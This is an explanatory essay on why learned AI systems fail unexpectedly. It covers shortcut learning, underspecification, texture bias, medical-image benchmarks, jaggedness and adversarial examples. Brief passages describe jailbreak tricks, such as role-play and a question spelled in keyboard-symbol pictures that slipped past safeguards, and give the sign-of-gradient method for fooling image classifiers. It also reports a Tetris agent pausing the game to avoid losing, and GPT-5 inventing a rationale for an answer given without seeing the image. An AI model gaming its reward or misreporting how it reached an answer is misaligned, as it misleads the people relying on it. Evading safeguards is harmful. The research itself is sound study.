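# Why learned AI systems fail in ways people do not expect, and what comparisons with animals show

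## The argument and the terms it uses

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, someone collects photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. This method produced spam filters, translation services and face recognition, as well as the chatbots and coding assistants of the 2020s. Such programs can do a task better than people and still make mistakes that almost no person would make.

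A common explanation is that learned systems lack the context and common sense that people rely on without noticing. The argument behind it took shape in the 2010s, when nearly every learned system did a single job, and it goes like this:

1. Developers fit a system to examples of a task.
2. The fitting procedure rewards right outputs on data like those examples, and only that.
3. Many different rules would earn the reward.
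4. The rule that training arrives at need not be the one a person would use.
5. So the system can fail on an input that would give a person no trouble.

Few researchers would dispute this account of training. They disagree about how often the learned rule differs from the human one in a way that matters, and about whether more data and better training remove the difference. The conclusion is only that a system can fail where a person would not.

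### Training, testing and a giraffe without spots

In 2023 a giraffe at a zoo in Tennessee gave birth to a calf without spots. The last known case predated the internet, so there were hardly any photographs of spotless giraffes online. Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who has blogged about the oddities of machine learning since 2016, looked at how image-describing programs described the calf. She recounts in a Scientific American interview, *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, that their descriptions included a spotted coat.

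This case can illustrate the field's main terms. Suppose a developer has 10,000 captioned photographs of animals. She fits a program to 9,000 of them, the training data, and keeps the other 1,000 as test data. If the program also captions those 1,000 correctly, it generalises, meaning that it does more than store the answers. But both sets come from the same source, and every giraffe in them has spots. One rule that would caption these giraffes correctly is to describe whatever coat the picture shows. Another is to write "spotted coat" wherever there is a long neck. The two rules give the same captions for every photograph in both sets, but different captions for the Tennessee calf, which has no spots. Meeting the calf is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use.

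D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the problem a precise form. Write P for the distribution that the training examples come from, and ℓ for a penalty that measures how wrong an answer is. Training searches a class of possible programs for an f that keeps the average penalty, or risk, low:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where the input X and the correct answer Y come from P.

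Testing on data from P measures the same quantity again, so a good test score guarantees performance only on future data of the same sort. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many programs with nearly the same low risk. To check for this in practice, they repeatedly trained the same kind of model on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the starting numbers. The models did equally well on ordinary test data but diverged on stress tests, which use shifted or purpose-made inputs. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

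The copies diverged, which suggests that misleading data were not the whole problem, since misleading data alone should make every copy go wrong in the same way. The experiments suggest that a sound rule is consistent with the data, but training may or may not produce it. They also suggest that steering training towards the sound rule need not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data.

### Which systems are still narrow

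The argument first concerned narrow learned systems, which are programs fitted to data for one task or a small family of tasks. The plainest case is an image classifier, which takes in a picture and puts out one label from a fixed list. The label can be as bare as "class 949", an example from *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), and one learns that it means strawberries by checking what the training photographs showed. A game player such as AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, takes in a board and puts out a move, and its training rewards winning. Both kinds are as narrow in 2026 as they were ten years earlier, and developers still build such tools. Shane told Scientific American that she sees the real value of AI in small applications like voicemail transcription, and she counts tailor-made drug discovery systems as a success.

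Language models do not fit this pattern. They learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, over enormous quantities of text. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the surprise that models with this one objective could solve a vast range of tasks. Developers then train the models further on examples of how to follow instructions, on human ratings of their answers, and on problems that the models work through in writing before answering. In 2025 such models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Many language models also take in images, so they can label pictures too.

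An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It searches the web, runs code or operates other software, and receives the results as further input. Chen and colleagues advise distinguishing the model alone from the model with its tools, because a claim about one may not hold for the other.

"Narrow" therefore describes the tasks of classifiers and game players, but not those of language models or agents. The steps about reward and rules still apply to these newer systems. A language model also learns from a particular body of data, and good scores on similar data don't show how it will perform on other kinds. But web text covers so many subjects, and states so much that a collection of photographs leaves out, that inputs unlike anything in training are much harder to find.

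### Common sense and context

Common sense here means the everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes that speakers leave unsaid because they assume everyone has it. Context means the facts about a situation that determine what an input means or what a request is for, whether or not the input contains them. Unlike common sense, context changes with every conversation.

In her TED talk *The Danger of AI is Weirder Than You Think*, Shane gives an example of an AI lacking common sense. She and a group of middle-school coders gave an algorithm more than 1,600 existing ice cream flavour names and had it generate new ones. The results included Peanut Butter Slime and Strawberry Cream Disease, which have roughly the form of real flavour names. Every student knew that people would eat the ice cream, but the algorithm could not learn this from a list of names.

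Drivers and pedestrians avoid accidents partly through eye contact and small body movements. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) lists the meaning of these signals among the things that self-driving systems do not understand. A failure of this sort can have either of two causes. The camera may not have captured the pedestrian's glance, in which case no rule could have used it, or the camera may have captured the glance but the system did not use it in its decision. Only the second case is evidence of a fault in what the system learned.

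### What "understanding" can mean

Mitchell and Krakauer write that until the rise of language models, AI researchers generally agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed the way people do, and saw the systems' unpredictable errors as a key sign of this. Much of the disagreement since then comes from using the word "understand" with two different meanings.

Chen and colleagues distinguish ability-based from model-based accounts of understanding with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements. EQUATION computes the distance as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, and ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. Someone with an ability-based account, which defines understanding as performance, may conclude that LOOK-UP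 understands falling objects better. Someone with a model-based account, which defines it as having the right internal representation, will prefer EQUATION because it contains the actual relation between time and distance. The two accounts come closer to agreeing when the test includes a time missing from the table, since EQUATION can still give an answer and LOOK-UP can't.

Both accounts have recent defenders. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) treats a domain as a set of questions, and understanding it as the ability to answer them satisfactorily. Any interesting set is far too large to ask in full, so a tester asks a sample and accepts some uncertainty. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing it models, and supports reliable prediction.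 He holds that current systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because what they learn does little to unify different phenomena.

Neither account is easy to apply. A system may have a good internal model that has no effect on its behaviour, as when a student knows Newton's law but keeps misapplying it. Performance can understate competence that would show under other conditions, or overstate it when a system has in effect practised for the test. A claim that some system "lacks common sense" therefore needs more than a single absurd answer: a pattern of failures across situations if the claim is about ability, or evidence from inside the system if it is about representation.

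### Two popular versions

Shane's 2019 book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* condenses the argument into five "principles of AI weirdness", which an extract in Outlook Business lists. They are that the danger of AI is that it is not smart enough, rather than too smart; that its brainpower is comparable to a worm's; that it does not really understand the problem its users want solved; that it will do exactly what they tell it to, or at least try; and that it will take the path of least resistance. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as an image-recognition program that mistook Darth Vader for a tree.

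In the five-step argument, many rules earn the reward, but nothing predicts which one a system will learn. Shane predicts that it will follow the path of least resistance and learn the easiest one. The experiments with random seeds suggest that the outcome is less predictable, because it can depend on accidents of training.

Shane later told Scientific American that the kinds of mistakes AI systems make had stayed the same from the beginning, and that text generators learn to sound correct, with nothing fundamental tying them to accuracy. This is a fair account of next-token prediction, but it describes the later stages of training less well, because developers then reward models for solving problems.

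Schneier and Sanders (2025) apply the argument to language models in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay in IEEE Spectrum. They point out that human errors cluster at the edges of what a person knows. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, does worse when tired, and is likely to admit to not knowing. Language models make errors at seemingly random times and fairly evenly across topics, and their wrong answers sound as confident as their right ones. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. Checking a model's work on the hard parts of a job therefore gives little assurance about the easy parts.

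Schneier and Sanders concede, however, that some of these failures resemble human ones. Small changes in the wording of a request can produce very different answers from a model, as pollsters find with people. Models favour familiar names, such as "America", over rarer ones, much as people seize on whatever comes to mind first. Some models lose track of the middle of a long document. Some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, are also used by con artists on humans. Schneier and Sanders still consider other failures alien. For example, a dangerous question spelled out in pictures made of keyboard symbols got past the safeguards of some models but would fool no human.

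Their account relies on examples and gives no counts. The claim that errors are scattered is a hypothesis that can be tested only by comparing people and machines item by item.

### A difference of kind, or an unevenness

Researchers now mostly discuss such errors as "jaggedness", meaning strong performance on some tasks and failure on others that people find as easy or easier. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. This definition uses human ability as the standard, but human ability is also uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of a human population.

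They also propose a jaggedness index. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores, cutting off extreme values. The index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so a model that is equally far above people at everything scores 0. In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, giving an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and the index fell to 0.91.

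The drop is calculated correctly, but the evidence behind it is thin. Morris and colleagues offer it as an illustration of the method, using only two tasks, and both tests have a maximum score. By the same formula, a model with perfect marks on both would still score about 0.47, because full marks are further above the human average in the contest than in the puzzles.

Gans gives a reason why the unevenness might persist as AI systems improve. He pictures tasks as points along a line, with scattered "knowledge points" where the AI has the right answer. Between neighbouring points a and b it must interpolate, and the expected squared error at a task x is (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a), which is zero at either end and largest in the middle. Users cannot see where the gaps are, and they land in wide ones more often than the average gap width suggests. If a bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8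 metres, the average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones, just as the pattern of the AI's errors remains when the errors get smaller. This result depends partly on Gans's assumption that knowledge is added everywhere at the same rate, and a developer who looked for the widest gaps would do better. His model also offers another reading of Schneier and Sanders, in which errors may look random because they cluster in places that do not match school subjects.

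The first of two positions is that people and learned systems differ in kind. Mitchell and Krakauer report the classic argument for it, which is that training on text teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning, so a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt one. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) renews the claim with a simple model of language that applies to people in conversation but, it argues, cannot apply to language models as developers now build and train them. The field was split when Mitchell and Krakauer wrote. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% did not.

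The other position is that the gap reflects uneven ability, which shrinks with better training. Keller and Eisenmann supply its main premises. First, a simple training objective does not imply simple internal processing, any more than evolution's "survive and reproduce" implies simple animals. Second, mental capacities come in degrees, even among humans, so failure on one variant of a task does not show that the capacity is absent. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) adds a possible mechanism from a small artificial task. A network that learned to predict the next board in a series had only patchily learned the intermediate sums it needed, which explained part of its failures.

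The unevenness in AI capabilities may not shrink steadily or soon. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects findings that some larger models do worse on certain tests and that accuracy can fall as a model spends more steps on a problem. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, expects capabilities to stay extremely uneven. The rarity or persistence of failures therefore does not settle whether the gap is one of degree, meaning uneven capability, or one of kind. The types of questions that systems still fail on as they improve are better evidence. If the gap is one of degree, the remaining failures should increasingly be on questions that people also find hard or that the training data barely cover. If it is one of kind, systems should keep failing on easy questions about familiar things where the answer depends on something that nobody thought to say.

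## How training rewards shortcuts

Labeling a photograph "cow" doesn't specify that the label refers to the animal rather than the grass under it. Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of cow and camel photographs, in which 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. The program could learn a background rule, which answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand and gets 95% right, or a shape rule, which uses the animal's outline. Outlines are harder to read because some animals face the camera or are half hidden, so suppose the shape rule gets 93% right.

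Training selects for a low average penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the background rule averages 0.05 and the shape rule averages 0.07, so training favors the background rule. That rule also does better on ordinary test photographs, which have the same mix of backgrounds. But if someone edits the photographs to swap grass for sand, the background rule scores 5%, while the shape rule still scores 93%.

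Using both cues doesn't help here. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the background rule is right and the shape rule wrong in 6.65% of photographs (0.95 × 0.07), and the reverse holds in 4.65% (0.05 × 0.93). When the rules disagree, the background rule is right 59% of the time. A program that has both answers and minimises average error will follow the background rule whenever they disagree, so it will also score 5% after the swap, even though it contains a good shape detector. Real networks weigh graded evidence, so a very clear cow might outweigh the sand, but training still favours the background.

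A few extra photographs can reverse the preference. The two rules tie when 93% of the animals have their usual background, so adding about 22 photographs of cows off grass for every 1,000 cow photographs, and doing the same for camels, would make the shape rule better. But the developer first has to suspect that the model relies on the background, and a score of 95% on the ordinary test gives her no reason to.

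### Why easy rules win

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. Nearly all the systems discussed here are deep neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple adjustable units. An overfitted rule works only on the training examples, so developers can catch it when it fails on ordinary test data. A shortcut works on ordinary test data too, and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data.

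Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: judging the shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), and checking the location. The network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects could appear anywhere. Larger networks have made similar mistakes with photographs. They misclassified cows on beaches, and one labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep, an example that Geirhos and colleagues take from Shane's blog.

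How easy a rule is to learn depends on the whole training set-up. The star-and-moon network connected every pixel to every unit, which made location simple to use. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken that shortcut. With cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classifiers, examples that the network already classifies correctly and with confidence add almost nothing to the total penalty. Once the network can classify most of the photographs by their background, training therefore puts little pressure on it to learn about shapes. The usual procedure for adjusting the network's numbers also favours simple functions, so a network can end up with a shortcut even when the intended rule would score slightly higher.

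Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution available. This explains little unless we can predict which solution is easiest, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to disentangle the factors that determine this. Their more useful claim is that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. In the cow example, ten times as many photographs from the same farms would still have 95% of the cows on grass.

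The problem extends beyond labelled pictures. One program that was supposed to learn Tetris learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

### Equal scores, different rules

In the cow example the shortcut has the lower average error, so every copy of the program should learn it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor's judgment may draw on information missing from the photograph, so the program with the lowest error on those photographs has to use the ink. But in practice the program would help make the diagnosis, before a doctor had marked the lesion.

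Suppose the shape rule also gets 95% right. Both rules then have the same average error, so what the model learns can depend on the random numbers that training started from. After the backgrounds are swapped, one copy might score 5%, another 95% and a third something in between. D'Amour and colleagues detected this problem, called underspecification, by retraining models with different random seeds.

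The remedy depends on which of these has happened. To fix a structural failure, a developer has to use different data or accept a lower score on the ordinary test. With underspecification, a developer can train several copies and keep one that also passes a stress test, perhaps without losing ordinary accuracy. Such a test might compare scores across groups of patients, use data from a new source, or change one detail of an input and check whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. A pass applies only to the copy tested, so a retrained version needs testing again even if its ordinary score is the same.

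### Texture against shape

The best-known experiment on visual shortcuts used images in which an object's surface conflicted with its outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested four convolutional networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. All four had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The researchers used a technique called style transfer to give one object the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these "cue-conflict" images in 16 categories, using only original pictures that all four networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

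The result is a score called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). The formula excludes answers that match neither cue, and a substantial share of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

A second experiment suggests that the training photographs are the cause. A network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an animal's outline, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. Trained and tested on these pictures, the patch network scored only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22%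 when trained on the original photographs. The same design can therefore learn to prefer either cue. Because texture is informative in ordinary photographs, ignoring it lowered the ResNet-50's top-five score on them from 92.9% to 82.6%. Training on both kinds of picture, and then again on photographs alone, removed that loss.

Later researchers have questioned what shape bias measures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested ordinary networks on cue-conflict images after removing the misleading texture from the background but not the object. This raised their shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures does, although the networks had not changed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows images in which the "texture" includes outlines of the object it came from, so a texture answer may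 partly be a response to shape.

A score based on conflicts also exaggerates small preferences. The program that had learned both the background and the outline of every cow followed the background whenever the two conflicted, so a conflict test would give it a shape bias of zero. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* by suppressing shape, texture and colour in a controlled way and measuring how much people and networks relied on each. They found that CNNs rely mainly on local shape (the form of small parts), and that newer designs and training methods can substantially reduce this reliance. The results also varied by field, with models for everyday images prioritising shape, medical models prioritising colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relying more on texture.

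Texture bias still appears in newer tests, though. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks mostly followed texture on a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet, a smaller image collection. Networks whose training also used language shifted markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) claims a similar shift from training modelled on the development of human sight. The broad claim that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape is therefore too strong, but the evidence that training can change which cue a network follows has held up.

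### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Conflicts between cues arise in medical data without anyone designing them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on new scans from both places and on scans from a hospital network in Indiana. The study used 158,323 X-rays in total. Records showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans, 1.2% of the NIH scans and 1.0% of the Indiana scans.

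They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on scans from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the two combined, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined AUC was higher because telling the hospitals apart also helped the network rank the scans.

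A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861, because 91% of the pneumonia scans in the combined collection came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the scans without pneumonia came from NIH. Knowing how common a disease is in a hospital is useful, and doctors use this information too, but it cannot distinguish a sick patient from a healthy one in the same hospital.

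Hospitals were also easy to recognise. A separate network identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai scans. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source. To find out whether pneumonia detectors used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

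| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new scans from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Networks did better on familiar hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but they did worse in Indiana than a network trained on balanced data. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia. The networks had also learned something about pneumonia. The original network, trained on both hospitals, scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained on only one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, though differences of this size could be due to chance.

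Early COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Many learned from data in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, as if every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021) recreated this set-up by combining 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The networks did well on new scans from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. So did networks trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

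DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues the network was using. Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left-right markers, arrows and edges of the image. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative scan rose by a factor of about a million, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds, because positive patients tended to appear in that position.

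The Spanish data had the same positioning difference, so a network could keep part of its score at a new hospital while still using the wrong cue. Testing on outside data can therefore miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the networks' performance to real signs of disease. They audited hundreds of models to allow for randomness in training, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

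### Medical questions with the picture removed

These X-ray networks were narrow systems, whereas recent language models that accept images can also answer written questions about a scan, which gives them other ways to reach an answer without reading the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from a medical journal's image quiz that clinicians agreed nobody could answer properly without the picture. Random guessing would get 20% right. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, scored 66.3% with the pictures and 37.7% without them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.4% and 37.1%.

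The models clearly used the pictures, since their scores fell by almost 30 points without them. The source of their other correct answers is less clear. The models may have memorised questions that were available online, or favoured common diagnoses, as a doctor forced to guess might. The answer options also mattered. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without pictures fell to 20%, which is chance. With pictures, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, since the wrong options no longer fitted the image.

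Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and replaced each picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers, but acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder. The models still gave the new correct answer about half the time, which they could hardly have done from the unchanged text alone.

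*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six collections of medical questions with images, 7,706 questions in total. Across 13 configurations of openly available models, average accuracy was 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. The wording of the options helped to explain these results. In 306 questions, the right answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Editing the options to remove this clue, while keeping the medical content and the right answer, lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. The models also chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often, which suggests that they had been following the clue and that the questions had not just become harder in general.

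Wang and colleagues then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer such clues, and accuracy without the image fell to 5.2%. That is well below what guessing gives on a typical multiple-choice test, so the selection probably favoured questions whose text points to a wrong answer. The low score doesn't show that the models had stopped using the text. These studies show that a high score on a medical image test can overstate how well a model reads images, but not that the model cannot read them.

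### Rats and students do it too

Picking the longest option is an old trick among students, and exam writers have long had advice on how to prevent it. Geirhos and colleagues use such parallels to argue that shortcuts are common to learning systems in general. They describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they had seemed to be telling apart subtle colours, which was surprising given their poor colour vision. The horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to his questioners' body language. They also imagine a student who memorises a chapter on Hannibal and gets a better multiple-choice grade than a student who tried to understand it.

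Like learned AI systems, animals can stop learning new cues once one works, which psychologists call blocking. For example, an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts food equally well.

So taking a shortcut is not in itself a sign of an alien mind. Learners differ in how much other experience they can fall back on. Someone who spent a week sorting cow photographs by their backgrounds would still recognise a cow on a beach, because she learned what cows are long before, for other reasons. People react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context affects people's judgments much less than it affects networks' judgments. An image classifier trained only on labelled photographs has no other experience of cows. If nearly all of those photographs show grass, it has little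 evidence that the label refers to the animal rather than the grass.

Language models have far more knowledge to draw on, since they have read a great deal about cows, pastures and pneumonia, but they may not use it when a shortcut is available. A student would notice if the X-ray were missing from her exam paper, even if she then guessed. In the test by Gu and colleagues, the older model GPT-4o often refused to answer without the image and scored 3.4%. GPT-5, instructed to give only its chosen option, usually answered. In one example, it answered without seeing the image, then made up a rationale when asked to explain its answer.

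## Small changes that mislead a model

Image classifiers can fail even when a change to an image is too small for people to see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with photographs that AlexNet, one of the four networks in the texture experiment, had labelled correctly. They altered the pixels so slightly that each photograph looked the same as before. In the examples they published, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", whatever it showed.

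They called these pictures adversarial examples. The term covers any input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Write x for a picture, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, f(x) for the label the network gives it, and l for some wrong label. The search is for the smallest change r such that

f(x + r) = l, with every value in x + r still between 0 and 1.

The exact answer is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 pictures was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture.

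Random changes do much less harm than adversarial ones. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after researchers added so much random noise that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Networks partly share their adversarial examples, even though copies of a network can diverge on unusual inputs. Digits altered to mislead one network caused a smaller one to make errors 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise caused no errors. The rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks. Some sharing occurred even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so the errors are not just accidents of a single training run.

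### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs little more than addition. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most e. To raise the score as far as possible, she adds e wherever the weight is positive and subtracts e wherever it is negative. In other words, she changes the inputs by e × sign(w). Every input then pushes the score up, and the total rise is

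e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × n × m, where m is the average size of a weight.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If the average weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker moves each value by a single brightness step, 1/255, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier converts scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, that is enough to raise the probability of "cat" from 5% to 95%, although no pixel has visibly changed.

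The same sum shows why random noise is so much weaker. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker chooses each direction by tossing a coin, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.015. Having fewer inputs also limits the attack. With the same weights, a picture of 28 by 28 grey pixels has only 784 inputs, and the worst one-step change moves the score by 0.03. This comparison assumes that the weights don't shrink as pictures get larger. If they did, the larger picture would be less vulnerable.

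Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated a deep network as if it were linear close to a given picture. They worked out which direction of change in each pixel would raise the penalty, then moved every pixel slightly that way. This misled many kinds of model. In the best-known example, a network that had recognised a panda called the altered picture a gibbon. Another network got 89.4% of handwritten digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%, after changes that were visible but left the digits readable.

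The success of this method shows that the linear approximation can find a harmful direction, but not that the network is linear along that direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether it is, using networks whose inputs divide into regions, with exactly linear behaviour inside each. If the linear explanation were right, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the adversarial direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. The sum still explains how a system with many inputs can be sensitive to tiny changes, but it is exact only for linear classifiers. It also doesn't explain why training produces weights that leave a network so vulnerable.

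### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the training data. A classifier has no reason to prefer ears or a tail to an equally predictive pattern that people can't see. For two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if it agrees with the label on average:

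E[y · f(x)] > 0

A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst permitted small change to x, and non-robust if such a change can cancel or reverse the agreement. A model can score well on ordinary test data by using non-robust features, just as it can by using a background shortcut such as grass. However, a person can notice the grass but may not notice a non-robust feature.

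To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every picture appeared to people to have the wrong label. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, and picked another class at random, such as "cat". They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

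The new networks learned a good deal about real cats, which should not have happened if the alterations had only exploited faults in the first network. In a second version, the old class determined the new label, so every dog, for instance, became a "cat". The new networks still classified many ordinary photographs correctly, whereas a network that relied on the visible animal would have called real dogs cats.

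| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The results suggest that the alterations carry real information about the classes that people don't notice. This would also explain why the same adversarial examples can mislead different networks, since networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar patterns. In a test of five network designs, those that learned most from the strangely labelled pictures also tended to be misled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

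Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite a researcher who built examples that did not fool other networks and that new networks could not learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. So both explanations can be right, for different examples.

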